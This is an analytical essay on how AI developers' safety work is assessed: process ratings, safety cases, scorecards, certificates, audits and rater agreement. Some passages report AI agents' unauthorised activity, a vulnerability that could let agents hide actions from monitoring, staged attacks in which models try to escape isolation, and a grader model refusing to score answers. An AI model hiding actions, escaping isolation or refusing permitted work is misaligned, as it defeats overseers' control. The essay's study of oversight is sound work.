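Safety engineers have long disagreed about how much a well-run process proves about the product. Critics point out that two companies can follow the same procedure and produce one safe product and one dangerous one. If the hazard analysis is wrong, a company that does every later step carefully will still build the mistake into the design. Critics also worry that a company under assessment will put its effort into the records that assessors read. They argue that a regulator should ask for evidence about the product itself, such as test results, analysis of the design and experience in service.

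Defenders of process evidence reply that some faults are very hard to control in any other way. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, separates random hardware failures from systematic ones. Engineers can estimate how quickly a relay will wear out from thousands of earlier relays, but they have no such failure rate for a mistake in a specification. The mistake also affects every copy of the product, so a backup built to the same specification fails at the same moment. Developers following the standard are therefore expected to use stricter development methods where safety depends more on the system. But it is hard to show how much each method reduces failures, as the Australian defence department's purchasing arm had conceded.

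AI models partly fit the defenders' description, because every copy of a model has the same weights and a flaw from training reaches all its users. But Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that nobody engineers such a model line by line to a full specification, and that developers discover its capabilities after training. A well-documented training process therefore gives much less assurance about a model's behaviour than a well-documented design process gives about a conventional program's.

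Process evidence is stronger when it concerns testing, because the meaning of a test result depends on how staff obtained it. Suppose one in five models at a certain stage is dangerous, and a sound test passes 95% of the safe models and 10% of the dangerous ones. When a model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.76), or about 3%. Now suppose staff accidentally trained the model on the test questions, so that the test passes 80% of dangerous models. A pass then lowers the chance only to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.76), or about 17%. The score sheet looks the same in both cases, but records of how staff kept the test data out of training would help a reviewer distinguish them. Checking such records is ordinary work for a process assessor.

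### Safety cases as the alternative

The main product-centred alternative to a process rating is the safety case. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A common form has three parts, which Lee and colleagues call claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot break into a company's network without human help, and give as evidence that the model failed in 200 realistic attempts. The argument must explain why this evidence supports the claim, for example by showing that the test networks were no harder to attack than real ones and that the model performed as well as it could. A reviewer can challenge any part of this reasoning.

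This addresses the critics' complaint because it reaches a conclusion about a particular system in a particular use, which a level 3 rating for hazard analysis does not.

Safety cases for AI also have weaknesses. According to Lee and colleagues, traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers can list hazards systematically, and the safety argument stays largely stable until the next design change. An AI system may change when a supplier updates the underlying model without notice. Developers also often lack an agreed right answer to test against, so they argue that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, whose safety may never have had to be proven.

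Product evidence can also have gaps that appear only when the model is used. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that had limited internal use. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, so they paused access and built new tests from those failures. A safety case based on the original tests would have been wrong, and a good process for monitoring and stopping internal use limited the consequences.

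A safety case for *training* a model is harder still, because the model does not yet exist. In its November account of its frontier risk management, OpenAI presents safety cases as a new process and says it also requires stronger evidence throughout training that the model behaves as its developers intend. It accepts that these requirements slow its releases. Such evidence can come from training and testing at a smaller scale and from checking safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, while it did this work.

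A safety case for training has to rely on safeguards, because results from smaller runs may not hold for a larger one. OpenAI similarly says that it relies heavily on security and isolation at its research stage because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. But a computer cluster stays isolated from the internet only if staff keep it configured correctly. The safety case therefore needs evidence about how well staff maintain the safeguards, and a process assessment could supply some of it.

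### What a comparison of ten developers could show

Rating AI developers and later counting their serious incidents would not work well as a test of whether ratings predict safety, because there are too few developers. With ten firms, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. That is as strong as the link between requirements analysis and productivity, the best result in El Emam and Birk's first study.

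Errors of measurement make the task harder, because they weaken the correlation that a researcher sees:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the outcome measure)

Suppose the true correlation between process capability and safety is 0.6, the ratings have a reliability of 0.6 and the incident counts a reliability of 0.5. The researcher should then expect to observe 0.6 × √0.30, or about 0.33. The last two columns below give the approximate chance of a significant result, first with perfect measurements and then with these imperfect ones:

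| Firms in the study | Correlation needed for significance | Chance of detection with perfect measurement | Chance of detection with imperfect measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 20% | Under 10% |
| 10 | 0.63 | Just under 50% | 15% |
| 20 | 0.44 | 80% | 30% |
| 70 | 0.24 | Over 99% | 80% |

A study of ten developers would probably find no significant correlation even if process capability mattered a great deal, so a negative result would be weak evidence that it doesn't matter. A positive result would overstate the correlation, because only correlations above 0.63 count as significant in a sample that small. If the study were expected to observe a correlation of 0.33, a significant result would have to be at least nearly double that.

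Even a reliability of 0.5 for incident counts may be too high, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose one developer averages one serious accident every two years and a safer one averages one every four years. If accidents occur independently, the safer developer has a 53% chance of having at least as many accidents as the other over two years.

Differences in detection could also reverse the result. A developer that has 10 incidents and notices 90% of them would record 9, while one that has 20 and notices 30% would record 6. The better incident handling process would seem to cause more incidents. Researchers could reduce this problem by counting only incidents that outsiders would notice anyway, such as break-ins at other companies, but those are rarer still.

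### Following process instances inside a developer

Researchers could instead compare process instances within one company. There are far more of these than developers, and the company defines and detects incidents the same way for all of them, at least over a short period. Several of the older software studies did this, though El Emam and Birk note that results from a single organisation are harder to generalise.

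Suppose a developer commissioned 80 test campaigns, each consisting of one outside tester's work on one model. Before anyone knew the results, assessors rated the developer's monitoring of the tester as L or F in 40 campaigns and as P (partially achieved) or N in the other 40. If models went beyond their permitted limits in 2 of the first 40 campaigns and 10 of the second 40, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide only about once in 40 such studies. Researchers would still have to compare campaigns on the same model, because a developer probably monitors its most dangerous models most closely, and better monitoring could therefore go with more incidents.

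Some of the records needed to test this already exist. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a broad review of its models' activity since July, had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents of unauthorised activity tied to its agents. If OpenAI also kept dated records of how it conducted each training run or test, independent assessors could rate them without knowing which ones had led to an incident. Ratings based on old records are less reliable than ratings made in advance, because staff may have gone back and added more detail to the records of runs that went wrong.

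Staged attacks would let assessors measure outcomes without waiting for real incidents. OpenAI directs teams of its strongest models to try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents from which they should be isolated. Assessors could first rate how well staff maintain each research cluster, then check whether the attackers find fewer weaknesses in the better-rated ones. Outsiders should carry out some of the attacks. The Straits Times reported that in a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

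Assessors could test the safety extension's basic premise in an industry with more companies, for example by rating the safety engineering of 70 medical device makers and comparing the ratings with later injuries and recalls. If the ratings failed to predict harm even there, where makers can state their products' intended use, relying on them for general-purpose AI would be hard to justify.

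## How are AI developers judged today, and how consistently?

AI developers have no public capability ratings, so outsiders judge their safety work in other ways. Nonprofits and universities publish scorecards, certification bodies issue certificates, and legislators have begun to require audits. Few of these judges have published figures on how often two of them would agree.

### Grades from a panel of experts

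The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is probably the best-known scorecard. Its July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale technological risks, collected public documents and sent the companies 35 questions, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they were assigned to review. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them across reviewers and then across domains.

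The table sets the results beside those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025):

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
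| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03, but that took it below 2.3, the minimum for a C+. The July report gives OpenAI a C in the table of results and a C+ in the text. The scores of the top three hardly changed between editions. The panel's membership was almost the same, so the reviewers may grade consistently, or they may have remembered their earlier grades. El Emam and Goldenson had warned of the second possibility whenever the same assessors return.

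The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers see only averages. A domain score of 2.0 could come from three reviewers who all gave a C, or from a B+, a C and a D-. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is larger than the reviewers' disagreement about either company. Adding a reviewer can also change a grade. If four reviewers average 2.3 and a fifth gives a 1.3, the average drops to 2.1 and a C+ becomes a C.

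Reviewers' comments show some of the disagreement. All reviewers had the same little information about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, but some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

Reviewers also choose their own weights for the indicators in a domain. By July 2026 Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause development, and one reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks still rose from C+ to B-. Reviewers praised the detail of the company's thresholds and its provision for external review, which may justify the higher grade, but readers can't tell how the panel weighed these strengths against the weakened commitment. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts set the weights and keeping them consistent.

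Some indicators have little to do with how well a company carries out its safety work. One records whether the company answered the institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on prohibiting the development of superintelligence. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, objected that the index does not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral releases models that users can download and modify. It also did not answer the survey, and the institute concedes that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

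### Scores against fixed criteria

Fixed criteria leave less to each grader's judgement. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria and 21 indicators for grading safety frameworks from A to F. The limitations it lists include the number of judgement calls, which restricts who could credibly do the grading, and the difficulty of telling six grades apart.

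SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, has a more detailed scheme. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist and is scored at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. One criterion is whether the company states in its framework the maximum risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

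Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores were to be expected because Stelling and colleagues measured the companies against an aspirational standard. Even a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored 10% or less on identifying new kinds of risk, which suggests that written policies are as weak on searching for unknown failure modes as practice was before the Hugging Face incident.

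One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, and another scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably improved the results, but no two people scored the same criterion independently, so the team could not calculate kappa (agreement corrected for chance). Stelling and colleagues admit that the boundary between 25% ("partially addressed") and 50% ("moderately addressed") is not always sharp. Lead assessors in the SPICE trials also had trouble telling apart the middle ratings on their scale.

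Unlike the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI published its reasons for each of the 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks. Another team could therefore easily rescore a random sample of 100 scores from the same passages and measure how closely the two sets of scores agree.

The scores are based on written commitments, so "we may consider" earns less than "we will", whatever the company then does. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They also checked whether a framework included a process, not whether the process was well designed, so a company could score well with thresholds that were far too high. SaferAI had helped write the third-ranked framework, which belongs to G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. The paper discloses this, but readers cannot verify that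 the scorers were impartial.

### Where two schemes grade the same firms

Five companies appear both in SaferAI's paper and in the two editions of the institute's index:

| Company | SaferAI, overall | Institute, safety frameworks, December 2025 | Institute, safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
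| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

The December index is the fairer comparison because it is closer in date to SaferAI's paper. SaferAI scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026. The overall rankings in the December index and SaferAI's paper put eight of the ten pairs of companies in the same order. Both exceptions involve Meta, which SaferAI ranked above Google DeepMind and xAI and the institute's panel ranked below them.

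Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference in assessments of Google DeepMind to their own focus on explicit commitments. They found that Meta's framework was more specific about how harm could occur and about monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The institute's overall grade also counts safety research, model cards and much else.

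Breadth can't be the whole explanation, however. In its safety frameworks domain, the institute uses SaferAI's indicator structure, but its own panel does the grading. The December panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+, a full grade apart, although SaferAI had scored them almost equally using similar indicators. The panel may have weighted the indicators differently, been more forgiving of vague wording, or let a company's general reputation influence its reading of one document.

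The weight given to each dimension can change how companies rank. SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, which puts Meta ahead of Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind scored 22% for risk identification, 21% for risk analysis, 27% for risk treatment and 12% for governance, while Meta scored 23%, 27%, 20% and 15%. If risk treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21.0%. A difference of one percentage point is therefore no basis for preferring either company's framework.

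Percentages from different scorecards are even less comparable. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Amazon 58% in an early rapid review of company safety policies, and SaferAI later gave Amazon's framework 18%. The two reviews assessed different documents against different criteria, so the lower score does not show that Amazon's policy got worse.

### The scorecards that measured agreement

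The clearest figures on agreement come from an index of what companies disclose. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), two researchers independently scored 10 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. They agreed on 85.2% of the scores, with a kappa of 0.67. They then discussed their disagreements and let the companies contest the results. Two later editions also reported the rate of agreement, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) and the one by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*:

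| Edition | Scores given | Matching scores | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 85.2% | 0.67 |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 85.3% | About 0.70 (estimate) |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 89.4% | About 0.78 (estimate) |

The estimates assume that each scorer awarded points at the same rate as the final average score, which was 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The same assumption gives an estimate of 0.68 for 2023, close to the published 0.67.

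These values would count as substantial agreement on El Emam's benchmark for process assessments. But choosing between yes and no is easier than choosing among four grades, and it is easier to settle whether a company has disclosed something than whether it does it well. A company that openly described a poor hazard analysis could earn the same point as one that described a good one. Even with this level of agreement, if two scorers differ on 15 of 100 indicators and neither is generally stricter, their totals for a company will typically differ by about 4 points.

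Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They turned eight commitments from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on public evidence. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. The commitments were hard to score as written. For instance, companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams but had not defined what would count as doing so. When scorers disagreed, the team wrote more specific criteria, much as VDA wrote rating rules for car industry assessors.

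A zero in this scheme can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. Eleven of the 16 companies scored 0% for protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep details of this security private, so the score for this commitment is especially weak evidence of what they do. An assessor with access to a company could tell whether it had done nothing or had only kept its work private.

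### Language models as graders

A language model could apply one set of criteria to thousands of documents at little cost. The published tests are encouraging but cover narrower tasks than grading a developer. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) had models sort test questions into the categories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with human experts at a kappa of 0.75 for questions about capabilities and 0.82 for those about behavioural tendencies.

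In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), two newer models scored AI systems' answers to safety tests and agreed with two human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to score 12 of the answers, which could be a nuisance in safety work, where a grader has to read about dangerous subjects.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) argues that high agreement figures can be falsely reassuring. It recommends that researchers report kappa together with other checks, such as whether a model's verdict changes when two answers swap places. It also warns that companies can alter the models they host, so a grader may behave differently a few months later. Assessments of AI developers face a further problem because the strongest grading models come from the companies being assessed. A grader might favour the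 company that made it, and running it twice would not reveal the bias.

Scorecard teams already use AI for the less contentious job of finding evidence. Wan and colleagues used AI agents to search for company disclosures, and Wang and colleagues used an AI search service, but people reviewed the results in both projects.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that index scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023, does not certify this either. It means that an outside body has checked how an organisation governs its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits, and found that it meets the standard's requirements.

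The auditors examine internal records and interview staff, so they see much more than people who compile scorecards. But the result is pass or fail, so a company that barely passed looks the same as any other certified company. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as it does under the safety extension. Two auditors could readily agree that a risk assessment exists and follows the company's procedure, but they have less basis for judging whether it is good enough for a model that might help someone attack a power grid.

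A certificate applies only to its stated scope. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers, and a certificate for running that service is not evidence of how those developers trained their models. Anthropic announced its own certificate in January 2025. A customer would need to read both scope statements before treating the two certificates as equivalent.

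No published study appears to test whether two certification bodies would reach the same decision about the same AI developer. Because most companies that seek a certificate eventually get one, such a study would also need to compare the faults each body found. Comparing only the final decisions could produce near-perfect agreement but a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, close to zero.

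### Audits by law and by promise

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer's own framework is also a poor basis for comparing developers. Suppose one company promises to stop any test within 30 minutes of a serious warning and takes 40. Another promises to "consider" stopping where appropriate, holds a meeting and lets the test run for three hours. Two auditors would probably agree that the first company broke its promise and the second kept it, so their judgments would be consistent but would favour the company with the weaker safeguard.

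The EU's code of practice comes closer to setting common criteria. Companies can sign it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, and all signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the same risk management criteria. SaferAI's experience suggests that people can still disagree about how fully a company has met each criterion.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. The standard auditors use will matter more for comparing companies than how often they audit. If they check each company against its own framework, the problem with "consider" will recur every year. If they check every company against a common list, they will need rules for partial compliance, or one auditor will report a minor gap where another reports a breach.

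Two California bills concern AI auditors. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have them enrol with a state agency, and the public could report misconduct to that agency. SB 813, also from 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems. A register could help exclude dishonest auditors, as licensing can for process assessors. But it would not make honest auditors agree unless the state or the profession also gave them common criteria and tested how they applied them. If private bodies each wrote their own criteria, a pass from one would not mean the same as a pass from another.

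In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, so a company that disliked one auditor's criteria could presumably look for another.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and METR's staff began doing so at Anthropic in October. Embedded evaluators can follow a question through internal records, which no scorecard team can do. However, they do not have to rate a fixed list of processes. If METR studied monitoring at Anthropic while another group studied security at OpenAI, even excellent reports might not show which company does either job better.

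### Four kinds of judgement compared

| | Evidence seen | Scale | Independence of the assessor | Known agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Mostly public documents, sometimes a survey | Letter grades, percentages or yes/no | Usually chosen and paid by a nonprofit or university | Kappa of 0.67 for disclosure in 2023; no comparable figure for the quality of safety work |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Internal records and interviews within the stated scope | Pass or fail | Outside body, normally hired by the company | No published figure for AI developers |
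| Legal audit | Depends on the law; can include internal records | Usually compliance or breach | Independent of the developer under SB 315 | None yet for SB 315, whose audits start in 2028 |
| Capability rating | Internal records and interviews about chosen processes | Four ratings for each attribute; levels 0 to 5 | Varies; the assessment report should state the category | Median kappa of 0.62 in the SPICE trials; none for AI safety processes |

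The two kappa values in the table come from different scales and different kinds of work, so they do not show which method is more consistent.

### Would capability ratings add anything?

Supporters of capability ratings can argue that an assessment could use internal evidence to compare companies, which other methods rarely do. Scorecards compare companies but rarely use internal evidence, while the auditors and embedded evaluators who see that evidence seldom produce comparable results. Suppose two companies' frameworks contain the same sentence about possibly pausing a dangerous test. SaferAI would have to give the sentence the same score both times, but an assessor with internal access might find that one company had paused after five of its last six serious warnings and the other after none.

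A common list of outcomes would also reveal matters that companies now treat differently or leave unstated. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, observes that safety frameworks often leave implicit how they define risk and why they chose their thresholds. International risk management standards, by contrast, emphasise that risk criteria should be justified and the whole system adequate. An assessor checking the outcomes of safety management would have to ask every developer for its risk criteria, including developers that had never written any down.

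Sceptics can reply that the institute and SaferAI had a shared list for safety frameworks, and their graders still disagreed about Google DeepMind and Meta. Both groups were reading published documents, whereas process assessors would have to judge confidential records as well, and two teams might not see the same ones. A capability level could also hide the most important difference between two companies, which is how much risk each has decided to accept. Companies would still have good reason to advertise their level, because "level 3" sounds more exact than "C+".

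The sceptics are right about capability levels. The argument for better evidence is stronger, but it supports giving evaluators access inside companies more than it supports any particular scale. Embedded evaluators could publish findings on each safety outcome without calculating a level. A scale becomes useful for comparing those findings across companies, and its value then depends on whether different assessors apply it consistently.

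Measuring agreement between assessors is practical, since the transparency index's researchers had two people score every item for 10 or more companies. The same could be done for safety processes on a small scale. Two assessors at Anthropic and two at OpenAI could separately rate the safety extension's outcomes and publish their rate of agreement, even if the companies kept the ratings confidential. At least one assessor should assess both companies, because otherwise a difference between the companies' ratings could just be a difference between the two teams.
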